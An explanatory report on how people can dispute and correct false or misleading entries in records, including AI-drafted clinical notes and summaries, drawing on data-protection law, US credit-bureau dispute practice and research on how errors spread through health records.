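A care summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. For example, it might say that a woman cooks for herself but omit that she has fallen twice while doing so. UK law helps her because it treats misleading data as inaccurate, according to Cumbria Police's guidance. Under the GDPR, she can ask the council to complete the record in light of its purpose, which is to judge how much help she needs. The Privacy Act similarly lets people challenge records that are incomplete or irrelevant.

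Her evidence is the fuller document behind the summary. She should point to the passages the summary left out and explain why they matter to the decision. If the summary came from a meeting whose recording is gone, she could use a hospital letter about the falls instead. The council will usually be more willing to add two sentences than to withdraw the summary. It may answer that what to include is a matter of professional judgment, but that answer is weak if the AI made the choice and the social worker can't explain it.

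A person disputing a risk score can check the data behind it, since arguing about the future rarely works. The system may have used somebody else's debts, counted one missed payment twice or relied on an address from ten years ago. Ordinary documents can prove any of these errors, and the record holder should then recalculate the score. It also helps to ask how accurate the system is for similar people. If only 5% of those it labels "high risk" go on to miss a payment, the label is misleading even if the calculation is correct.

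The most important things to preserve for a score are the input data and the model version, because nobody can repeat the calculation without them. People may also have stronger rights over scores than over drafted notes. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The person can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. In 2025 the Court held that they are also entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data.

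### Who should bear the burden when the source is gone

Under the existing rules, a record holder can reject a person's challenge to an AI-written sentence for lack of evidence, even if the holder deleted the recording. This is awkward because the holder also chose the software, set the deletion date and approved the text.

Häuselmann and Custers propose reversing the burden of proof for data that AI systems infer. When a person contests an inference, the record holder would have to stop using it or correct it as requested, unless it could show that its interests in keeping the contested version outweigh the person's. They model this on the right to object in Article 21 of the GDPR. Their proposal covers inferences such as predictions and emotion data, so applying it to every AI-written note would extend it.

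There is a good case for taking that step at least part of the way. People can rarely prove that they didn't say something, but a record holder can keep a transcript or have staff check contested passages before the audio is deleted. If missing evidence counted against the record holder, it would have a reason to do so. *Deldits* also lends some support, since it is hardly reasonable to require evidence that the record holder itself has destroyed. No court appears to have applied the judgment to an AI-written note yet.

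But some people deny things that are true. A parent may dispute an accurate report of a threat, and a patient may regret telling a doctor about his drinking. If a denial were enough to remove an AI-written sentence, a child's file could lose a warning that someone needs. Such a rule might also lead record holders to keep every recording for years. It would also be odd to give a note drafted from a recording less weight than one a tired doctor wrote from memory, with no recording to check it against.

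How much a denial should count depends on how often people deny true statements. Suppose people read 100,000 AI-written statements about themselves, 500 of which are fabricated, and deny 250 of the fabricated ones. If they also deny one in every 1,000 true statements, that adds about 100 denials, and roughly 70% of the denied statements are false. If they deny one in every 100 true statements, that adds about 1,000 denials, and only about 20% of the denied statements are false. These numbers are invented, but the lower rate seems more likely for routine clinic notes and the higher rate for records in custody battles.

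A limited shift in the burden of proof would therefore make more sense than a full reversal. The person would have to identify the sentence and explain specifically and plausibly why it is wrong. If an AI system drafted that sentence and no source survives, the record holder would then need support beyond the signed note, such as another document or a clinician who independently remembers the conversation. Without it, the holder should stop presenting the sentence as fact.

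Correcting an unsupported statement doesn't always require deleting it. An unsupported mention of drug use in a urologist's letter can be deleted. An unsupported report of a threat to a child could stay in the file, marked as unverified and AI-drafted, so that a social worker knows to ask about it. The person would get less than a full correction, but the next reader would know how little evidence supports the report.

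Any such rule depends on knowing that AI wrote the item, which the record holder knows and the affected person often doesn't. A holder that kept no record of who or what drafted each sentence could avoid the heavier burden by saying it can't tell. If the holder was using an AI drafting tool at the time, it is fairer to assume that the tool wrote the disputed sentence unless the holder can show otherwise.

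## How disputes are investigated: the evidence from credit reporting

After someone asks for a correction and sends evidence, the record holder has to find out whether that person is right. Hospitals, councils and police forces publish very little about how they do this, but more is known about credit bureaus. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 and later ordered a national study of how accurate credit files are, and regulators and courts have made the bureaus explain how they handle disputes. Equifax alone, one of the three nationwide bureaus, processes about 765,000 disputes a month, according to the *Consent Order* (2025), its settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that supervises it.

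The evidence from credit reporting shows how large companies handle disputes from individuals when the law requires them to investigate. Most of it concerns mistakes by people and ordinary software, so it can't show how often AI errors remain after a dispute.

### From a letter to a two-digit code

The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* gives a credit bureau 30 days to carry out a "reasonable reinvestigation" free of charge, plus 15 more if the person sends further relevant information during that time. The bureau must tell the source about the dispute within five business days and pass on everything relevant that the person sent. It must delete or change any item that it finds to be wrong or incomplete, or that it can't verify. It can stop early if it reasonably decides the dispute is frivolous. A person who disagrees with the result can add a short statement, and later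 reports containing the item must normally mention the dispute.

The consent order describes how Equifax handled disputes in practice. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings, but no other public document describes what happens to a dispute inside a bureau in such detail.

Suppose a woman wrote to Equifax to dispute a missed loan payment on her file, and enclosed a bank statement to prove she had paid. An Equifax agent would pick one or two numeric codes that described the problem in general terms, and perhaps add a line of text. The codes and the bank statement would go to the lender through e-OSCAR, a system that Equifax owns jointly with three other bureaus. The lender would check its own file and send back a two-digit code meaning that the item was accurate, needed changing or should be deleted, with new data if the item needed changing. It could not explain what it had checked.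 In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax accepted the data supplier's answer without any review.

Much of what the woman wrote could be left out when her dispute was passed on. Equifax's procedures encouraged agents to choose from a few generic codes, and the CFPB found that the text added to the codes was sometimes "cryptic or garbled". People who filed disputes online had to choose from preset descriptions that covered less than a quarter of the codes.

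Her bank statement might not have helped either. Equifax could settle some disputes itself if a document met its standards, but it generally wanted the person's name, address and full account number, and many genuine documents show only part of the number. It didn't publish these criteria or tell people why it had rejected their documents. Its agents also broke company policy by not looking at most documents people uploaded online.

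When the source's answer contradicted the person's documents, Equifax followed the source. For disputed bankruptcies, it relied on a contractor's automated search of public records, and until February 2023 it generally didn't send the contractor the person's documents. Equifax didn't instruct agents in its policies to check the federal courts' database, which costs little to use and would have settled many of these disputes.

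The result letters caused further confusion. Some said that Equifax had both verified and deleted the disputed item. Between February 2022 and May 2023, about 250,000 people received a letter saying that the investigation was still in progress when it had already ended. The letter gave them no reason to complain or send more evidence.

In its *Complaint* (2025), the CFPB accuses another bureau, Experian, of similar failings. It alleges that the company sometimes fails to pass on people's documents and accepts sources' answers even when they make no sense. Experian denies this and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly. According to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, a court refused in October 2025 to dismiss the case, and the two sides were still gathering evidence in 2026.

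### What "verified" means

When a lender checks a disputed item against its own file, it can catch mistakes that happened between the lender and the bureau, such as a payment that the bureau attached to the wrong account, but not mistakes in the file itself. If the file wrongly records a missed payment, the bureau's copy matches it and the lender confirms the item. The borrower then gets a letter saying that the missed payment has been "verified", although the lender has checked only that the two records match.

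To find out whether she paid, someone would have to check the source of the lender's file, such as the payment records. This often isn't difficult, but it takes a person time, and a system that returns a two-digit code gives the lender little reason to spend it.

The same check is even weaker if AI wrote the source's file. For example, a lender's AI summary of a phone call might record that a borrower accepted a debt when she had disputed it. If she complains to the bureau, an employee at the lender will open the file and find a fluent, dated note of her accepting the debt. The note looks like independent evidence, so the employee may confirm the debt more confidently than if the file contained only a balance. If a hospital wrote the disputed note itself, it has no outside source to ask.

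US credit law requires a bureau to delete or change an item it can't verify, a strong protection that the GDPR doesn't clearly offer. The rule puts the risk of missing evidence on the record holder. But if a matching entry in the source's file counts as verification, an AI fabrication in that file will pass as verified.

Some disputes may not get even this check. In arguing for stronger state laws, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), a US advocacy group, criticises court decisions that excuse bureaus from correcting an error if they can describe the dispute as "legal" or the inaccuracy as not "objective and verifiable". A bureau could easily make the second argument if a customer disputed an AI system's inference that they were "evasive".

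The bureaus gave a House of Representatives subcommittee figures on how disputes end, and the subcommittee's chairman published them in a letter to the CFPB (Clyburn, 2022). The table shows what happened to the items people disputed in 2021.

| Outcome, 2021 | Equifax | Experian | TransUnion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified as reported | 52.9% | 35.3% | 50.6% |
| Disputed information updated | 42.2% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
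| Only other information updated | Not reported | 12.2% | Not reported |
| Deleted | 5.0% | 4.8% | 23.5% |

None of these rows is a count of corrected errors. Experian and Equifax told the subcommittee that an update may only add recent information, such as a new payment. Some of the verified items were presumably wrong.

TransUnion deleted almost five times as large a share of disputed items as the other two bureaus did, although people disputed a similar number of items with each. The bureaus probably have different rules about when to delete an item and when to update it, since TransUnion's files are unlikely to have contained five times as many items that deserved deletion. The outcome of a dispute may therefore depend partly on which company handles it.

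### What volunteers achieved with help

The best evidence on how well disputes can work comes from the Federal Trade Commission's national study, published in 2013. The FTC recruited 1,001 people who were meant to match the general public in age, income, credit score and other characteristics. A study associate helped each person look for possible errors in their reports from the three bureaus. The researchers encouraged participants to dispute any error that could affect their credit standing, then obtained new reports and scores and compared them with the old ones.

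In *FTC study reports on inaccuracies in consumer credit reports*, the law firm Hunton notes that about 26% of participants found at least one error that might affect their score. The FTC found that 20% of all participants disputed an error and got at least one report changed. The change affected the scores of 13% of participants, and 5% improved enough to move into a better risk class, which could mean a cheaper loan. About one person in 250 saw a score change by more than 100 points.

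Four out of five people who filed a dispute got some change, while in 2021 Equifax and TransUnion left about half of all disputed items as they were. These figures aren't directly comparable because the first counts people and the second counts items. A volunteer who disputed five items and got one changed counts as a success in the FTC's figure, but the bureaus would report four unchanged items. Volunteers probably also did better because an associate could explain entries they had misunderstood and make sure the real errors were described clearly.

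The study shows that ordinary people with some help can find errors that bureaus then agree to correct. The 5% who moved to a better risk class would represent millions of people nationally. The study is weaker evidence of how many errors credit reports contain, because a source may agree to delete an accurate item when checking it would cost too much, and a bureau may refuse to change a false one. People who already suspected a problem may also have been more likely to take part, and matching participants to the public on age or credit score wouldn't fix that.

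The study also does not show what people achieve alone. Without an associate, fewer of them would have read all three reports, and some would have missed an error or given up on the form. A credit report is also easier to check than a case file, because most people can recognise a loan they never took out. The 20% is therefore a poor guide to how many patients would get an AI-written note corrected.

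The FTC published a follow-up in 2015 on people whose disputes had remained unresolved. "Unresolved" meant only that the bureau had disagreed with them, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC continues to press concerns about credit report accuracy in follow-up report* (2015) points out that the FTC treated these as potential errors. Of the 121 participants, 37 now accepted that the disputed information was correct. The other 84 still believed that at least some of it was wrong; 38 of them planned to continue their dispute, 42 planned to give up and four were undecided.

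Nearly a third of these people came to agree with the bureau, although some may just have been tired of arguing, so not every rejected dispute should be treated as a failure. But half of those who still saw an error were giving up, even though they had received more help than most people get. The FTC's survey couldn't establish who was right, but if these people were, their files still contained errors and their complaints no longer appeared in the statistics.

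### How much time staff have

TransUnion had 171 people responding to disputes and CFPB complaints in 2021, and the disputes covered 37,935,475 items, or about 222,000 per person. Someone working 2,000 hours a year on nothing else would have about 32 seconds per item, which isn't long enough to read a letter and compare it with a bank statement.

The 32-second figure holds only if staff looked at every item, and they clearly didn't, because TransUnion referred 80% of the disputes it received to the sources. TransUnion didn't report how many disputes it received, but Equifax's averaged between two and three items each. If TransUnion's were similar, its staff would have had about seven minutes for each dispute it didn't refer. The real time could be much shorter, because Clyburn notes that some of the staff may have had other duties and that TransUnion couldn't say how many hours they spent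 on disputes. TransUnion told ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, that it has since added staff, but wouldn't say how many.

Experian did report staff hours, so its figures can be used to check this reasoning. Its staff spent about 222,000 hours on disputes in 2021, or roughly 21 seconds for each of the 37.4 million disputed items. Yet Experian also reported an average of about seven minutes of staff time per dispute. Both numbers can be right if the average dispute covered around 20 items, or if staff never handled most disputes and the average covers only those they did handle. The second explanation is much more plausible, because 20 items per dispute seems far too many.

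By its own estimate, Equifax spent about three times as many hours as Experian on slightly fewer items. It cut the number of people involved from 1,300 in 2019 to 1,040 in 2021 and attributed the reduction to automation.

Automation can help the person concerned when a lender's file already shows that a debt has been paid off, because software can update the bureau's copy faster than an employee could. But when the lender's file is itself wrong, the software has no other evidence to check it against. These disputes most need a person's time, and the system can't identify them from a code such as "not mine".

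### Relief rates

People who can't resolve a dispute with a bureau can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint, requires the bureau to respond and publishes how the bureau closed it. A bureau can report that it provided relief, for example by changing a credit report, or that it only gave an explanation. In each year from 2019 to 2021, the bureaus received at least 22 times as many disputes directly as they did complaints through the CFPB, but they don't regularly publish the results of the direct disputes.

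ProPublica (2026) analysed the complaint data and found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate started to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax had no similar fall.

ProPublica links the declines to the Trump administration's cuts at the CFPB. In February 2025 the agency's new acting director ordered it to stop nearly all its work, and it later froze investigations and dropped enforcement cases. The agency had approved an action against TransUnion in July 2024 over problems similar to those at Equifax, but never brought it.

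Equifax had signed its consent order days before the change of administration. It agreed to pay $15 million and make reforms that address most of the failings described above. Equifax has to show people every dispute code, tell them what documents it accepts and stop adopting sources' answers without evaluating them. It must also track which sources confirm suspiciously many disputed items or attract repeat disputes, and remove data from sources that persistently fail to investigate. Staff must be able to see a dispute's full history for three years.

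The order is a plausible reason Equifax's rate held up, but the evidence is thin. Equifax had about a year to make many of the changes, so those changes can't explain much of what happened in early 2025. The order also didn't specifically cover complaints that came through the CFPB. Knowing that a regulator was watching may have mattered more than any one reform.

The bureaus blame the complaints, telling ProPublica that many are illegitimate and come from credit repair companies, which charge people to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones. TransUnion said it now uses an internal channel for third-party complaints that lack sufficient documentation. Experian didn't answer specific questions about its decline. Experian's *CFPB Factsheet* (2021) had earlier reported about 259,000 submissions in 2020 from 56,000 submitters, an average of between four and five each. Some of those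 submitters were probably credit repair companies, but people whose errors go uncorrected also have to complain repeatedly.

Bad complaints can't easily explain why Equifax's rate held up while the other two fell. Many people complain about all three bureaus at once, and credit repair companies had no obvious reason to spare Equifax. ProPublica describes a Texan who complained about a fraudulent account and got relief from Equifax but not from Experian or TransUnion.

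The CFPB gave another explanation in a statement that PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026) dates to 24 June. It said companies had used different definitions of "closed with non-monetary relief", the category that includes corrections to a credit report. It also said the three bureaus together closed 2.1 million complaints this way in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024.

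These numbers are compatible with ProPublica's. Complaints were increasing quickly, so more people could get relief even if a smaller share of complainants did. If Experian provided relief in less than 1% of its cases, nearly all of the 2.1 million must have come from the other two bureaus. The CFPB had an interest in playing down the effects of its retreat, but its point about definitions is serious. If Experian corrected a file and recorded the complaint as "closed with explanation", its relief rate would fall even though the person got what they wanted.

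Relief rates have also changed sharply before. The CFPB reported that the bureaus provided relief in nearly 25% of the complaints it studied from 2019, but in less than 2% of those from 2021. The share of justified complaints is unlikely to have changed that much in two years. According to the CFPB (2023), the bureaus had failed to review most complaints because they suspected, without good evidence, that third parties were involved.

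The relief rate therefore mostly measures how a company decides to handle and label complaints. It doesn't show how many false items the bureaus removed in 2025. To find out, someone would have to take a random sample of closed complaints, compare the files before and after, and check the disputed items against original documents. The FTC did the first part of this for its volunteers, but nobody appears to have done it for complaints to the CFPB.

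### When the evidence is good and the bureau still refuses

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, had better evidence than most. Her credit reports listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband, and her score fell by about 85 points. She wanted to move with her disabled father into a more accessible home, but couldn't have qualified to buy one. The loan's account manager confirmed that she wasn't responsible for the debt.

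She disputed the loan twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB in June 2025. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers, but did not address her documents. In December she sent another dispute by certified mail and included the account manager's letter. TransUnion replied by postcard that it didn't believe the dispute had come from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026, and they had not yet responded in court when ProPublica published her story.

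Sheppard had noticed the error, seen the record, asked for a correction and supplied proof from the source, but her case failed at the investigation stage. What the bureaus checked isn't public, but the dispute may have failed because the lender's database still listed her as a borrower and its automated reply repeated this despite the account manager's letter. TransUnion wouldn't discuss her case, but told ProPublica that it can't change information without "sufficient documentation and clear instruction from the consumer", both of which she appears to have given.

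Credit bureaus don't have to investigate disputes from third parties who lack the person's permission, and between 2019 and 2021 they discarded at least 13.8 million submissions that they suspected came from such parties. Signs they looked for included similar fonts, ink colours and envelopes. Clyburn points out that plain white envelopes are very common and that the CFPB offers a template letter for people to copy. A bureau could phone or write to the person before discarding a dispute, although credit repair companies that send thousands of identical letters do waste investigators' time.

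An omission can be even harder to fix. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that his mortgage history had disappeared from his credit reports and that the bureaus refused to restore it. Lenders then told him he didn't have enough years of credit, although he had been paying the mortgage for a decade. The statute gives people a right to dispute an item "contained in" their file, wording that fits a false debt much better than a missing mortgage. Abdul-Bey made progress only after ProPublica contacted the mortgage company, which apologised and said it would investigate.

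People can also sue, as Sheppard did, but the US Supreme Court has limited who can claim damages. In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to buy a car, and the dealership ran a credit check. TransUnion's report carried an alert that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others American companies may not do business with. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files.

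The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* in June 2021 that only people who had suffered concrete harm could seek damages in federal court, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. TransUnion had sent businesses reports on 1,853 of the 8,185 class members during the period in question, and the Court accepted that those people had been harmed. The other 6,332 could not sue for damages over the false alerts in their files because TransUnion had not sent their reports to anyone in that time. Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Rules Injury at Law Insufficiently Concrete* quotes the majority's comparison: "A letter that is not sent does not harm anyone".

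The comparison to an insulting letter left in a drawer is not very convincing for a credit bureau, because most people who write such a letter never intend to sell it. Justice Kagan made a similar point in her dissent, quoted in *Grokking the Supreme Court’s TransUnion Decision* on Eric Goldman's blog, when she asked why it was so speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. The majority's rule does have a practical advantage, since it keeps companies from owing damages to thousands of people for errors that never affected them.

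The ruling is based on the Constitution's limits on federal courts, so its reasoning applies beyond credit reports. Someone who discovers a false AI-written entry before a record holder has shared it is in the best position to prevent harm and can still dispute the entry, but may have no federal claim for damages. Greenberg Traurig's *No concrete harm, no standing* notes that the case concerned only damages, and that whether someone can sue for an order to change a company's conduct is a separate question. State courts don't have to apply the same constitutional limit, so a claim may be possible there if state law allows it.

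## Correcting the copies and stopping the error from returning

A record holder that agrees to a correction usually changes one entry in one system. By then, staff and software may have copied the false item into several other records, and any of those copies can reintroduce the error into the corrected entry.

### Following a false diagnosis of diabetes

Suppose a woman in the United States tells her doctor that her mother has diabetes. An AI scribe writes that the woman herself has diabetes, and the doctor signs the note. Four months later she reads the note, and the practice agrees to correct it. The table shows where the diagnosis may have gone by then, though systems differ in the details.

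| Copy | Who holds it | Does the correction reach it automatically? | How the error can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed note | The practice | Yes, but the old sentence may stay with an amendment attached | A doctor copies the old text into a new note |
| Problem list | The practice | Often not, because it is a separate field | Software fills in new notes and letters from the list |
| Referral letter | A specialist | No | The specialist's reply lists diabetes, and the practice files it |
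| Insurance claim | The health insurer | No, the practice has to send a corrected claim | The insurer reminds the practice that she is overdue for a diabetes check |
| Risk score | The insurer or a hospital | Only if someone fixes the input and reruns the calculation | A nurse enrols her in a diabetes programme because of the score and notes this in her chart |
| AI summary | Whoever ran the tool | No, and a new summary depends on what the tool reads | A clinician pastes the summary into a new note and signs it |

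The practice should first fix the problem list, the running list of a patient's conditions, because clinicians often read it before anything else and other software uses it. A doctor who amends the note can easily leave "type 2 diabetes" on the list.

The specialist's reply can do more damage than the original note because it looks like confirmation. The specialist never tested the woman for diabetes and only repeated what the referral letter said. But anyone at the practice who later doubts the correction will find a reply from a second doctor that seems to contradict it.

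The claim is easiest to fix before the practice sends it. Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, recommend checking AI-written hospital records at that point, because staff can often still compare the record with its sources. An audit after billing may find the error too late to correct the claim easily. Smith works for a company that reviews hospital documentation and would benefit from more such checks, but the argument about timing is sound. Smith and Judeh concede that the checks need trained staff, may delay claims and aren't worth the cost everywhere.

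The risk score is the hardest copy to recognise, since nobody can tell from the number alone that diabetes is part of it.

In the real London case, the patient first thought his eye-screening invitation was an administrative mistake. Nolan reports that the patient had a routine blood test the next day, where a nurse questioned the diagnosis and looked through his history with him until they found the AI-written entry. Correcting that entry might not have removed him from a list the screening service already held.

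### How errors persist in health records

Errors spread through medical records long before AI scribes, mainly because clinicians copy old text into new notes. Some patients in the 2017 survey by Bell and colleagues reported mistakes from copying and pasting, or billing codes for conditions they said they didn't have. Some clinicians fixed errors quickly, but others ignored or derided the patients who reported them. One patient's notes still listed "missed appointments" after the patient had explained that the clinic had cancelled them.

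British patients describe similar problems. Almost all focus group participants in *Patient and caregiver perceptions of electronic health records interoperability in the NHS* had come across wrong or incomplete information in their records during appointments, and they often said the same mistakes persisted over time. Many had become the final check on their own records, and some disliked this role because they lacked medical knowledge or couldn't remember every detail. We can't tell from either study what share of errors persist.

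Sorin and Klang argued in JMIR Medical Informatics in August 2026 that researchers should measure the safety of AI scribes after clinicians have signed the notes. They were responding to an editorial by Coiera and Fraile-Navarro that asked whether evaluations of AI scribes measure what matters. Sorin and Klang give the example of a wrong dose in a note, which the next medication list may repeat. If a note leaves out the reason for a treatment plan, a later clinician may follow the plan without knowing why.

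The letter calls for studies that follow each error from the visit through the draft and the signed note to later notes, referrals, orders, disease registries and AI summaries. At each step, researchers would check whether anyone had corrected the error and whether it had affected care. The letter has no data of its own, but it identifies a real gap, since studies such as the UC Davis pilot stopped at the drafts. A longer study might also find that many errors do no harm because nobody reuses the sentences containing them. That would help hospitals decide which copies are worth tracking down.

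### AI summaries that repeat false entries

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, November 2026) reports an experiment on part of this chain, using the records of 300 real hospital admissions from before AI scribes. One language model reworded a passage in a patient's record and added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in it. The added diagnosis was always tentative, presented as a possibility the doctors had not ruled out. A second model then summarised the hospital stay twice, once with the planted diagnosis in the record and once without it.

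The main model in the study repeated the planted diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when the condition often occurs alongside the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The difference could be due to chance. Rates among five other models ranged from about 3% to 31%. Summaries that repeated the diagnosis nearly always kept it as a possibility rather than stating it as confirmed.

Even a possible diagnosis can lead to tests and treatment. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the planted diagnoses were unsupported by the record. The model had repeated seven of those, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. Standard scores for overall summary quality didn't detect the problem, so a hospital that monitors only average quality could miss it.

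The true rate for the woman with the false diabetes entry could be higher, because her chart states the diagnosis as fact in several places. Smith and Judeh cite a test in which leading models accepted and elaborated on invented medical claims written in a confident clinical style. The rate could also be lower, because Liu and colleagues used only models that anyone can download, and the strongest commercial models may do better. Their experiment also tested a single step, so it doesn't show what happens when AI summarises its own summaries year after year.

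In a test where AI summaries of earlier notes filled up to half of a record, later summaries were slightly less accurate than when copied human text took up the same space. The difference was about half as large as the normal variation between two attempts by the same model. Having AI reword the copied human notes had no clear effect, so the harm came from the content of the AI summaries.

A summary may also leave out a correction. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians giving feedback on AI summaries of real charts reported missing information more often than fabrications. If the practice keeps the false sentence and attaches an amendment, the tool could repeat the sentence and omit the amendment. Nobody appears to have tested how often this happens.

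False diagnoses can also acquire false details. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a test on simulated family practice records, one AI summary stated that a doctor had raised the dose of a patient's diabetes medication because of "worsening control". The doctor had actually raised it because the patient tolerated the starting dose.

Errors can also spread between organisations through letters written with AI. According to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool*, a London hospital trust has used AI since August 2025 to help write discharge letters from patients' records, and the NHS plans to offer the tool nationally. Doctors' groups want more evidence that it is safe. A family doctor who has already removed a false diagnosis could receive it again in one of these letters if the hospital's record still contains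 it.

### Duties to pass on a correction

Article 19 of the GDPR requires a record holder to tell every recipient of personal data when it corrects the data, deletes it or restricts its use. Someone who asks for a restriction during a dispute can therefore expect recipients to hear about the restriction. The UK version has the same wording.

The record holder doesn't have to notify recipients if this is impossible or would take "disproportionate effort". A hospital that sent a false diagnosis to three insurers can hardly claim either, but a council that published a false statement in a report can't reach everyone who read it. A careless organisation that kept no list of recipients might also claim the exception because it doesn't know whom to contact. Article 19 sets no separate deadline and doesn't specify what recipients should do with the notice, although EU recipients have their own duty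 to keep data accurate.

US federal agencies must tell earlier recipients about a correction only if they had to log the original disclosure. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020) explains that agencies must log most disclosures to outsiders and keep the log for at least five years. They don't have to log sharing within the agency or releases that freedom of information law requires. One court held that the tax agency didn't need to log giving records to its own criminal investigators, so this rule wouldn't require it to tell them about a later correction. Another court noted that agencies don't have to log conversations. People harmed by an agency's failure to keep an accurate log can sue for damages.

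HIPAA's rules for health records, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (2020), instead require a provider that accepts a correction to make reasonable efforts to inform anyone the patient names as needing it. The provider must also inform anyone else it knows has the information and might rely on it to the patient's detriment. It must ask the patient to agree to these notices.

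In the diabetes example, the practice should therefore inform the specialist and the health insurer, who must then amend their records. The rules don't require the specialist or insurer to notify anyone they passed the diagnosis to, so those recipients may not receive the correction. A life insurer that had obtained the woman's chart would have no duty under HIPAA to change anything.

The Privacy Act is stronger than HIPAA when the record holder refuses a correction. A federal agency has to tell the earlier recipients in its disclosure log that the person disputes the item. Under HIPAA, the patient's statement of disagreement goes only with later disclosures.

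Under the U.S. Code, credit bureaus must notify earlier recipients of a report only if the person asks and names them. The person can name anyone who received the report in the past six months, or in the past two years if it was for employment. The provision covers deleted items and statements of dispute, but doesn't mention items the bureau changed. If a bureau corrects a debt from $9,000 to $900, the borrower may have no right to make the bureau tell the landlord who saw the larger figure.

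There is little public evidence on how often hospitals, companies and agencies send the notices these laws require. More is known about the companies that supply credit data. America's Credit Unions' *Spring 2024 Supervisory Highlights*, a trade body's summary of CFPB findings, describes companies that kept reporting deposit accounts for several years after deciding that the accounts were fraudulent, and didn't tell the bureaus to delete them. CFPB examiners told the companies to review their past records and fix this.

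A bureau can also block a correction that the source wants to make. In its lawsuit against Experian, the CFPB alleges that lenders tried in 2020 to remove people they had wrongly listed as joint users of an account. According to the CFPB, Experian's software rejected some of these changes, staff who reviewed them still didn't remove the people, and more than 1,700 files stayed wrong.

### Deleted items that come back

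US credit law has unusually specific rules on "reinsertion", the return of an item that a bureau deleted after a dispute. The bureau may put the item back only if the source certifies that it is complete and accurate. Within five business days of doing so, the bureau must notify the person in writing, identify the source and explain the right to add a statement. It must also have reasonable procedures to stop deleted items from reappearing. Neither the GDPR nor HIPAA has a comparable rule.

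The consent order against Equifax describes how these procedures can fail. Equifax usually "suppressed" a deleted item, removing it from credit reports but keeping a trace in the system. If the same item arrived again, the software could match it to that trace and block it. Sometimes, though, Equifax erased the item completely and had nothing to compare with new data.

Even when there was a trace, Equifax generally blocked a new entry only if certain fields matched exactly or almost exactly. A lender might delete a disputed debt and then sell it to a debt collector, whose entry could get through because it came from a different company. Some sources could also send files that overwrote corrected information. The CFPB found that Equifax didn't give people the required notice in these cases.

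People who noticed that an item had returned had trouble getting it removed again. Equifax had no code for this kind of dispute, so it treated the complaint as new and didn't tell the source that the person had already won. If someone disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days, Equifax presumed that the later disputes were frivolous unless they contained new information.

The CFPB similarly alleges that Experian blocked a deleted item from returning only if the same source sent it again, and that it could have caught items sent by other sources by comparing details such as the original creditor's name. It also alleges that in 2019 and early 2020 Experian deleted more than 100,000 disputed items because it had not investigated them in time, then investigated later and put some of them back. Someone who saw a debt disappear could reasonably have thought the dispute was over.

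Exact matching would work even worse for AI-written text. After a practice deletes "type 2 diabetes", a new summary might contain "T2DM" or "takes metformin for high blood sugar". Software has to compare diagnosis codes and meanings to catch these, and a person should check likely matches in case the patient has since developed diabetes.

### Deleting a false item or marking it as wrong

Deletion protects people from readers who would believe the false item or wonder whether it was partly true. But if no record of the item remains, nobody can explain a past decision that relied on it, and software can't recognise the item when it returns. Whether deletion is best depends on who reads the record and whether anyone has acted on the item.

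Credit bureaus should remove false items from the reports lenders see. A lender needs to know what someone owes, and a note about a debt that never existed can only cause suspicion. The bureau should keep a hidden record of each removed item for its matching software and auditors to use.

Medical records need to keep more of their history, because a false entry may be the only explanation for a prescription. The practice should take diabetes off the problem list and mark the original sentence as wrong, with the correction beside it. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, has an "entered-in-error" status that the practice can use to mark items other systems should not treat as real.

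If nobody acted on the item, there is less reason to keep it where every clinician can read it, especially if it is a stigmatising claim, such as drug use that the patient never mentioned. The provider could move the old wording to an archive with restricted access.

An AI tool can still misread an error that has been marked. Liu and colleagues give the example of a doctor who, only because the patient keeps asking, writes that a cancer is unlikely to return. An AI system might interpret this as a sign that the doctor is seriously considering a recurrence. It could make a similar mistake with "diabetes entered in error, patient does not have it". Record holders should therefore keep marked items out of the text they give to summarising tools, unless the summary is meant to explain past treatment.

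Child protection and court files also need to keep the original, marked as containing an error. In the Australian doll case, erasing the false report would have hidden what the court had read. The working file should contain the corrected version, and only people who need to review past decisions should be able to open the old one.

In police intelligence, the main risk is that officers act against someone simply because their name is in the database. Police should remove an unsupported entry from search results but keep a restricted log of the removal and the reason for it. Without the log, another officer could add the same person again from the same faulty arrest report.

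After recalculating a wrong risk score, the record holder should replace the old score wherever staff use it, but keep it on file with its date to show which decisions relied on it.

### Reopening past decisions

None of these correction rules clearly requires an organisation to reconsider decisions it made because of a false item. A lender that learns a debt was deleted, for example, doesn't have to reconsider a loan it refused because of that debt. HIPAA comes closest, since it requires the provider to inform those who may have relied on the item, but they decide what to do next.

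The record holder should list the decisions made between the day the error entered the record and the day it was corrected, beginning with those still doing harm. For the woman in the example, a doctor should first check whether she is taking a drug she doesn't need. The practice can then correct the claim, and the insurer can recalculate her risk score and take her out of the diabetes programme. If a life insurer raised her premium, she should send it the correction and ask for a new quote, because it may not hear about the correction from anyone else.

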